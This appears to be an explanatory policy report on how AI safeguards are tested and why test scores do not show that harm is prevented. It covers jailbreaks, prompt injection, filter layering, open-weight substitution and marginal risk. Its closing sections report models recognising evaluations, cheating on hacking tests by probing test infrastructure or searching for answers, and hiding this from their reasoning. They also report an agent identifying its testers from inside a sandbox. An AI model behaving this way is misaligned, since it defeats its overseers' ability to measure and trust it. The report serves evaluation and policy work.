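# Choosing AI safeguards for policy when their effectiveness is unmeasured

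## What AI safeguards are and what is not known about them

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Most of the current policy debate concerns safeguards for general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The same system may draft a letter, debug a program and explain how a virus infects a cell. Its developer cannot list in advance every use that might go wrong, so the safeguards have to cover uses nobody planned for.

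Companies chose these measures for themselves at first, and mostly they still do. But the European Union, California and South Korea have now passed laws on how AI developers manage risk, and other governments are working out what to recommend or require. Governments have very little measured evidence of how much harm any particular safeguard prevents. The main survey of that evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, after a November 2025 update on safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

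### The families of safeguard

The earliest way to intervene is to filter the data a model learns from. A developer worried about biological weapons might remove certain virology papers so that the model never learns what is in them. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It is also hard to do well, because the datasets are enormous, the filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

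Safety training changes how a model uses what it knows. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. A model that would have explained how to build a bomb learns to decline. Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse the attacks. Both methods have known weaknesses. Raters tend to reward answers that please them, so models learn to flatter. Adversarial training covers only the kinds of attack someone has already thought of. Researchers have got past the safety training of some models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

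Input and output filters are programs that run separately from the model. An input filter can stop a request for a nerve agent recipe before it reaches the model, and an output filter can withhold an answer that contains one. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks still defeat them.

Companies can monitor use by looking for patterns across a user's activity. A company might notice that someone has been asking for pieces of malware for several weeks and close the account. A careful user can make this difficult by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, such as asking in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Strict enforcement also catches legitimate users, including researchers who probe models to make them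 safer.

Some safeguards apply mainly to AI agents, which take actions such as running code, sending emails or buying things. Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to edit files in only one folder and have no internet access. These limits can also block useful tasks, such as booking a flight. Human oversight has a person review what the system proposes before it happens. A shopping agent, for instance, might have to show the user its plan and get approval before it pays. But people are slow, and they tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias.

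Watermarks help people trace an AI system's output but do not stop anyone from producing it. For example, an image generator can alter pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a newspaper with the right detector can then check whether a photograph of a politician came from that generator. This does not work if someone has removed the watermark, which Bengio and colleagues say can take only fairly simple editing.

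Developers also use organisational measures, such as checking customers' identities or releasing a model to a small group first. All of these measures fail some of the time, so developers combine them, a strategy called defence-in-depth. If the safety training fails, the output filter may still block a harmful response. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons, and researchers have shown that an attacker who designs an attack against each layer in turn can get through several.

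The number of layers that remain also depends on who runs the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who runs it on their own machine can leave out the filters and the account monitoring, so that only what the developer built into the model itself remains. Even those built-in safeguards may be removable. Bengio and colleagues describe work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a set of techniques for making a model lose dangerous knowledge. The effects of filtering the training data appear harder to undo.

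### Performing well, reducing harm and being worth the cost

People who say a safeguard "works" may mean that it performs well in tests, that it reduces harm in the world, or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They often move from one claim to the next without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

In an example with invented numbers, testers make 100 attempts to extract instructions for making a biological weapon, and an output filter stops 95 of them. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that defeat the safeguard in a given test. Here it is 5 per cent, so the filter performs well in testing.

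Suppose that 40 people a year seriously try to get this help from the model, and that the filter stops 38 of them, the same 95 per cent as in the test. If 36 of those 38 then download an open-weight model that gives them the same instructions, the filter has kept the instructions from only two of the 40 people, or 5 per cent. If those two would have failed in the laboratory anyway, for lack of materials or skill, the filter has prevented no harm. This possibility can't be ruled out, because Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in a passage of its safety framework that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), where it writes that another developer releasing an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards could raise the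 baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

Even if the filter prevents some harm, it might not be worth using. It has to run on every exchange, which costs money, and it will sometimes block legitimate ones. If a system gives a billion answers a day and the filter wrongly withholds one in 10,000, there will be 100,000 mistaken refusals a day, some of them to doctors and vaccine researchers. A small reduction in the probability of a pandemic could justify both the expense and the mistaken refusals. But the same money might prevent more harm if a government spent it on controlling the sale of laboratory reagents.

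A bad test score also does not show that a safeguard is useless. A filter that an expert can beat in an afternoon will score badly in a test with expert attackers, but it may stop a much larger number of people who give up after one refusal.

### What the evidence supports

Nearly all of the published evidence is about how safeguards perform in tests, and even those results are mixed. Late in 2025, attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. In August 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, showed several leading models falling short of a minimal standard against readily accessible jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

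There is much less evidence on whether safeguards prevent harm in the world. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 update that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", and that experts disagree significantly about whether current approaches are appropriate or sufficient. Three months later, the 2026 edition reported that evidence on real-world effectiveness was still limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to tell how far current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them.

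A safeguard whose effectiveness is uncertain may still work, and some families of safeguards are more uncertain than others. Developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, so there is plenty of experience with it, whereas mathematical proofs that a model will behave safely have hardly been used outside the laboratory. No family has a good estimate of how much harm it prevents. One reason is that developers replace their models so quickly that a study of a safeguard under realistic conditions may describe a product that is no longer on sale. Attackers change their methods too. Another reason is that few organisations check systematically whether the controls they document correspond to real-world outcomes, according to an analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

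Bengio and colleagues add that developers' approaches to technical safeguards "vary widely". One example is the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. In the versions that the 2026 edition compares, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, Microsoft would subject a "high" model to further review and mitigation, and OpenAI would require security controls and safeguards. These companies also define "high" differently, so a regulator could not compare their ratings directly.

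In regulation, a best practice is usually a measure that a credible body recommends, whether or not anyone has measured its effect. But Bengio and colleagues say that for technical safeguards "best practices are not yet established", so a policy that tells every company to follow best practice has no settled list to refer to. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find no stable scientific consensus. They separate that problem from two others: emerging AI safety practices sometimes clash with established risk management, and companies sometimes fail to carry out measures that everyone already agrees on. The distinction matters for policy because more research may produce a consensus, but it won't make companies carry out measures they already know they should.

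The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, counted over 40 types of policy instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to codes of ethics. It found that these instruments, too, rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues frame the 2026 edition around what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful and may then find them hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm in the meantime. The UN panel restated the problem in July 2026, saying that it may be too late to make a decision by the time the evidence for it exists.

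The dilemma arises because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years and evidence about risks and remedies comes in slowly. The evidence is slow partly because researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and because results in pre-deployment tests differ from performance in real use, a problem called the evaluation gap. It is also slow because developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the problems that came up in development and the results of internal tests. Waiting therefore does not produce evidence unless somebody does the research and developers disclose more of what they know.

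Both sides of the dilemma have already appeared in practice. Some early rules base a developer's obligations on how much computing power went into training its model. Developers have since found that they can make a model considerably more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold on training does not count that computing. The other side appeared in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. They released the models with stronger protections rather than wait for proof of the danger, and nobody has shown how much harm, if any, those protections prevented.

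### Four kinds of rule, and who writes them

A government that decides to act must still choose what kind of rule to write. The output filter against weapons instructions is again the example.

- A prescriptive rule names the safeguard a company must use: every provider of a general-purpose chatbot must run an output filter that screens for weapons instructions.
- A process rule sets out how a company must assess, document and report risk, without naming the safeguard: the provider must study how its model could help a weapon-maker, record whether it uses a filter and why, and report how the filter did in tests.
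- An outcome-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company: outside testers must fail to get the instructions in, say, 99 attempts out of 100, whether the provider manages this with a filter or by some other means.
- An adaptive rule has a built-in procedure for changing it as evidence arrives: the filter requirement might expire after two years unless the regulator finds that it has worked.

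An adaptive rule must also be one of the other kinds, because its procedure must have something to change. A company with no filter could comply with a pure process rule if it did the assessment and reported it honestly. Recent laws on advanced AI lean towards process rules. California's SB 53, for instance, requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect risk.

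Several kinds of body share the decisions. Legislatures create the duties, as the European Union did with its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. Regulators apply those duties to companies, often using more detailed guidance. In Europe, much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Standards bodies write formal specifications for checking conformity. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, although Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for AI risk management predate general-purpose systems and were designed for narrower ones. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluate models and publish technical guidance, and the other bodies can use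 their results.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many of the richer ones, lack the expertise to assess the leading models, so they depend on a handful of institutes abroad or on what the developers tell them. In most cases the developer still decides whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check that judgement before release.

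## How safeguards are tested and what the tests show

Most of what a regulator can learn about a safeguard comes from tests. Developers run many of these, sometimes with an outside firm, and government institutes run others. The same safeguard can get very different scores depending on the test designer's choices.

### The steps of a test

Testers start by choosing a harm and writing requests that the system should refuse, such as requests for help growing a pathogen. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 requests in ten categories for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's newer filters, reports results on eight questions, and an attack had to get detailed answers to all eight to count as a complete success. The long list is better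 for finding gaps in coverage, while the short one is meant to test for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic considers these attacks the most likely to enable real harm.

The next choice is who attacks the system and what limit they work under. Testers may be specialists, members of the public competing for a bounty, or other AI models, and the limit may be a number of attempts, hours or dollars. They may work through a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little work and is easy to repeat, or adapt to the system's responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test. For the fixed list, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. The earlier models therefore do badly on the list, and comparing models on it tends to exaggerate how much the new one has improved. OpenAI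 also took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the new model's training, to check that the model had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

When the tester runs the attempts, it matters which safeguards are switched on. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters it uses in production, so the results describe one layer of protection. Other tests attack the whole product. Either can be useful, but a regulator has to know which one it is looking at. (Some models can also tell when they are in a test.)

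Testers must then judge the outputs, which is hard because a model can comply with a request and still give an answer that is wrong, vague or available in any library. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks also cut the model's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. Testers deal with this in different ways. The Italian institute had five AI models review every apparent success and required at least four to agree. OpenAI scores answers in its adaptive tests by whether they could meaningfully help someone do the harmful thing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how often a model complies, but warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not capture whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

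Researchers and developers can disagree about whether a safeguard has been bypassed. After a researcher said they had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the company reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained only general information from public sources, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. An outsider would need to see the outputs and know the subject to decide who was right.

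Finally, the tester reports a number. A count of successful attacks gives a trivial bypass the same weight as a disastrous one, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed scale for rating their severity. It has drafted a scale for cyberattacks that adds up scores for how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone else could find it. The total depends on when the bypass is scored. For example, a bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects that flaw.

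### Four measures

The attack success rate is the most common measure, but it means little without the number of attempts. The invented filter in the previous section stopped 95 out of 100 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. OpenAI therefore reports results for its adaptive attackers by the number of attempts they are allowed. If they are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

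A second measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find an attack that works reliably. This is useful when persistent experts eventually beat every system, because the success rates would all be close to 100 per cent but the hours could still differ a lot. FAR.AI uses a version of this measure, estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend.

A filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on both of these measures, so a test also needs the rate of wrongful refusals, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A developer can usually lower this rate by letting more dangerous requests through, or block more dangerous requests by refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", meaning that they block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic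 made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, made fewer wrongful refusals than Fable 5's had at launch, though they would still block some benign uses.

The last measure is added computing cost, usually as a percentage of what the model itself uses.

### When a test finds no failures

If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the safeguard's failure rate may still be above zero, but the result can be used to set a rough upper limit on it. If the safeguard fails on a share p of attempts, the probability that it withstands n attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. So if the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, there would be a less than 5 per cent chance that none of the 300 attempts succeeded.

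The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is roughly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The bound is about 10 per cent after 30 such trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

The bound requires the tester to report the number of trials, n, and to draw those trials independently and at random from the situations the regulator cares about. "No failures" could describe ten trials or ten thousand, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300. OpenAI faced a related limit when it planted tempting opportunities to cheat in very difficult hacking exercises. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, pursued them in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6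 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the zero "provides limited evidence about other tasks". Even with a very large n, the bound would cover only exercises like those.

The bound does not hold against someone who is searching for weak points. If a filter misses one phrasing in every 1,000, a test with 300 random phrasings has a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. An attacker who keeps trying new phrasings will need about 1,000 tries on average, which is not many for a computer program. The attacker can then reuse the phrasing that worked, and the filter's failure rate against them rises to nearly 100 per cent. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), a test limited to existing attack prompts would have put the miss rate of a monitor (a program that watches what an AI system does) at 0.5 per cent or less. After several weeks of trying, the researchers found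 three ways past it.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. It published its first public overview in December 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings will inform policy decisions. In its safeguard tests, the Institute's staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's rules. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they got were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

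The time an expert needs to get past safeguards has risen a great deal for some systems. The Institute tested two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the second. This is good evidence that developers can make an expert's job much harder, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It is weaker evidence of how much harder, because it covers only two systems. The expert also used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding that weakness.

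Other systems have improved much less. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies cited the Institute's finding that breaking safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A regulator can therefore learn very little about a model's defences against fraud, for example, from a 40-fold improvement in another area. The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it chooses to protect.

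More capable models do not seem to be safer by default, so a government can't count on safeguards improving just because models do. The Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

In 2026, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reports that it took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The published result therefore applies to the safeguards before the update.

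FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. The cost of reliably getting help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack varied more than a hundredfold between them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak using those attacks would cost at least $14,000. This is consistent with the Institute's finding that every system eventually falls, because the estimate covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran. A $14,000 cost is also more likely to stop a curious teenager than a government.

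### Prompt injection

AI agents also face indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Bengio and colleagues collected the success rates that developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, counting an attack as successful if it worked within ten attempts. The rate fell over that period, but only to about one in two.

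Developers have since published more detailed figures. VentureBeat reported results from a February 2026 Anthropic system card for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from Gray Swan, an outside testing firm that ran 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer.

| Source | System | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed |
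|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Major models, late 2025 | 10 | about 50% |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic agent, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic agent, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic agent, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The three sources used different attacks on different tasks, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are safer than Anthropic's. Comparisons within one source are sounder. Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, and attacks succeeded less than a third as often against OpenAI's newer model as against the one before it.

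The Anthropic figures also show that repeated attempts are not independent. With safeguards off, the agent resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of cases. If each attempt had a separate 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86 per cent of the time, and almost certainly within 200. The agent seems to be easy to hijack in some situations and very hard in others, which a single average would not show.

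How much a model has improved also depends on the test. On OpenAI's own automated test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that worked fell from 3.77 per cent to 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's test, the improvement was threefold. Part of the difference may arise because one test counted single attempts and the other counted 15. But OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra against the same family of automated attacker it used in its test, so I expect Gray Swan's result to be the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar doubt applies to this result if those attacks too were designed to beat the older model.

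### Filters and the arithmetic of layers

Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests probably have the most complete published figures of any safeguard, covering all four measures. The first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Members of the public in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

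Anthropic next tried a filter that reads the question and the answer together. It more than halved successful attacks in human testing but raised computing costs by 50 per cent. The version Anthropic described in January 2026 works in two stages. A check that needs very little computation screens the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter. This version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. Over a month of real traffic, it wrongly refused about one harmless request in 2,000.

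In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in this system and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expresses this as 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries. That rate fairly describes how hard the testers had to work, but it isn't the chance that an attack succeeds, since someone who knew of the vulnerability could use it repeatedly. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak should also include a date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

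Testers can calculate how much a second filter adds by measuring how often both filters miss the same request. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of harmful requests get through (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

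When two filters' failures are partly correlated, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each filter misses 10 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 per cent. A developer who assumed the failures were independent would calculate a miss rate of 1 per cent, less than a fifth of the true rate.

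How filters are combined also matters. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second filter checks only what the first one flags, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Two independent stages that each missed 10 per cent of harmful requests would together miss 19 per cent, which is worse than using one filter alone. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive. It can be, because a false alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal. The design saves money and reduces wrongful refusals. If each stage independently flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, both would flag only one in 10,000.

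Anthropic found in testing that its internal check and its larger filter each catch things the other misses. Their failures are therefore not perfectly correlated, but the correlation could still be 0.1 or 0.9. Measuring it on ordinary test requests would not show how often the layers fail together under attack, because an attacker will look for requests that every layer misses. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's, so every layer had failed against those attacks.

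### Training data and watermarks

Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out its filters or retrain it, so testers have to examine the safeguards the developer added during training and whether they withstand retraining. The natural measure is how much further training is needed to restore a dangerous ability. By that measure, filtering the training data appears to work better than unlearning, as the previous section noted.

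The evidence here is much thinner than for filters on closed models. Bengio and colleagues describe the advantage but give no success rate. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, but adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective the technique can be in practice. A full test would also have to measure the loss of useful knowledge, since a model with no virology knowledge would be safer in one respect but no help to a vaccine researcher.

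Watermarks need a different test because the attacker is trying to fool a detector rather than get an answer. The test should count how often the detector misses an AI-generated image after someone has removed or damaged the mark, and how often it wrongly flags a real photograph to which someone has added a forged one. Bengio and colleagues say that removing or forging a mark can take only relatively simple processing, but they give no rates. Detectors that look for other signs of AI generation may be unreliable, and their performance differs between text, images and audio. If a newspaper checking a photograph finds a watermark, that is some evidence that the picture came from an AI system. Finding none is much weaker evidence that it did not, since the generator may never have added one or someone may have removed it.

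## Why a good test result does not show that harm is prevented

A test of a safeguard counts blocked attempts, but a regulator wants to know how much harm the safeguard prevents.

### From blocked attempts to prevented harm

A basic estimate of how many people a safeguard stops is the number who try to misuse the system, multiplied by the share it blocks and by the share of those blocked who do not succeed some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year each try once to get help with a serious crime from a chatbot. Its filter blocks 90 per cent of them, as it did in testing, but 60 per cent of those blocked get the same help from another model. The filter then stops 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360 people from getting help, which is 36 per cent of those who tried, compared with a test score of 90 per cent. The other 640 get help, 100 of them from the chatbot and 540 from another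 model.

With other values, the number of attempts prevented out of 1,000 would be:

| Share the filter blocks | Nobody succeeds elsewhere | 30% of those blocked do | 60% do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 630 | 360 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 693 | 396 | 99 |

If 60 per cent of blocked people succeed elsewhere, raising the filter's score from 90 to 99 per cent prevents only 36 more of every 1,000 attempts. Keeping the score at 90 per cent and halving the share who succeed elsewhere prevents 270 more. A regulator who sees only test scores would have no reason to try to reduce that share.

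Also, not everyone who gets help will commit the crime. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 people could carry it out. If the filter stops these 100 as often as it stops everyone else, and they switch models as often, it prevents 36 crimes. But people who are good at crime may also be good at getting past filters. If half of the 100 get through, and 90 per cent of the rest find another model, the filter prevents five crimes, though its overall score could still be 90 per cent.

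### Substitution and marginal risk

Substitution happens when a blocked person gets the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative, since users can run them without filters. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, describes offenders who use ordinary software to retrain open models on their own computers, which a filter on a commercial image generator cannot prevent.

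How much harm a filter prevents depends partly on how good the alternatives to the filtered model are. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when a closed model gains a new hacking ability, people blocked by its filter may have no good open-weight substitute for some months. After that, they can switch to an open-weight model. The same filter could therefore prevent a lot of harm in spring and very little by the next winter, even if its test score stayed the same.

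How much harm a safeguard prevents also depends on the safeguards on other models. In October 2026 the Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, though further training might undo it. If developers could make such filtering last, fewer people would find a substitute, and other developers' filters would prevent more harm. Restricting access to a biological AI tool also achieves little if a coding agent can re-create it, and the Institute has tested whether agents can rebuild published tools from limited information.

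The share of blocked people who succeed elsewhere is hard to measure, because a company has no record of what users do after they give up on its chatbot and download another model. The filter can still reduce harm when users switch. The second model may be slower or less accurate, and some people who could have done serious harm with the first will do less with the second.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what existing systems and other technologies already pose. Suppose that without the invented chatbot, 600 of the 1,000 people would find help elsewhere and succeed. With the unfiltered chatbot, all 1,000 succeed, so it adds 400 successes. With the filter, 640 succeed, so the chatbot adds 40. The filter therefore removes 90 per cent of the chatbot's marginal risk while reducing total successes by 36 per cent. A developer could correctly quote the first figure and a critic the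 second. People dispute how much weight policy should give to marginal risk, but both sides need to know what people can already do without the system. Each new unprotected model raises that baseline, which makes every other model's marginal risk look smaller even if total harm is rising.

### Tests that differ from real use

The calculation also assumed that the filter would block 90 per cent of attempts in use, as it did in testing. The evaluation gap between tests and real use makes this doubtful.

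Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest that policymakers ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, not that it can reason like a graduate in general. They write mainly about capabilities, but the method works for safeguards too. A developer may have good evidence that its filter blocked 95 of 100 weapons questions in a test, but not that the filter protects the public from AI-assisted weapons. They recommend that developers state which claims their tests support, and why, before deploying a system in a critical area such as healthcare.

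Tests can differ from real use in how much computing an agent gets. The UK AI Security Institute points out that standard evaluations cap this amount, and it found that raising the cap changes how difficult a task the agent can solve. A criminal has no reason to keep to the tester's cap. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task proves a system can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far an ability seen in one context carries over to another.

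Other differences come from the law. In the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material even to test a safeguard, so developers either test stand-in concepts or don't test at all. As a stand-in, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people wearing glasses, though the training pictures included none. Similarly, a model trained without abuse images might still produce them by combining ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. How well the stand-in predicts the real case is unknown. Law enforcement agencies could lawfully check, but may lack the money or expertise, according to Kale and colleagues.

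### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Test environments can reveal a lot to a model. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the Institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

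Anthropic checks its models' internal activity, as well as what they write, for signs that they recognise a test. According to company figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43 per cent of automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected recognition of a test to some concrete choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell which way to adjust the audit results, or by how much.

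A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) estimates how much telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. peralice gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, but made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). A test as obvious as that line would therefore have shown about a fifth of Fable 5.2's usual rate. The experiment covers only one task and one added line, which peralice chose as the most telling change from an earlier post and whose results peralice calls very tentative.

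Models also cheat on tests. In the Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, cheating means taking an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label does not imply an intention to deceive. The Institute looked at hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. Some searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the software that ran the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each of five models:

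| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the Institute used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. Asking the models did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. The Institute therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. Testers may not have time to do this before a release.

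Cheating can change a test result a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so substitution can evidently happen inside a test too.

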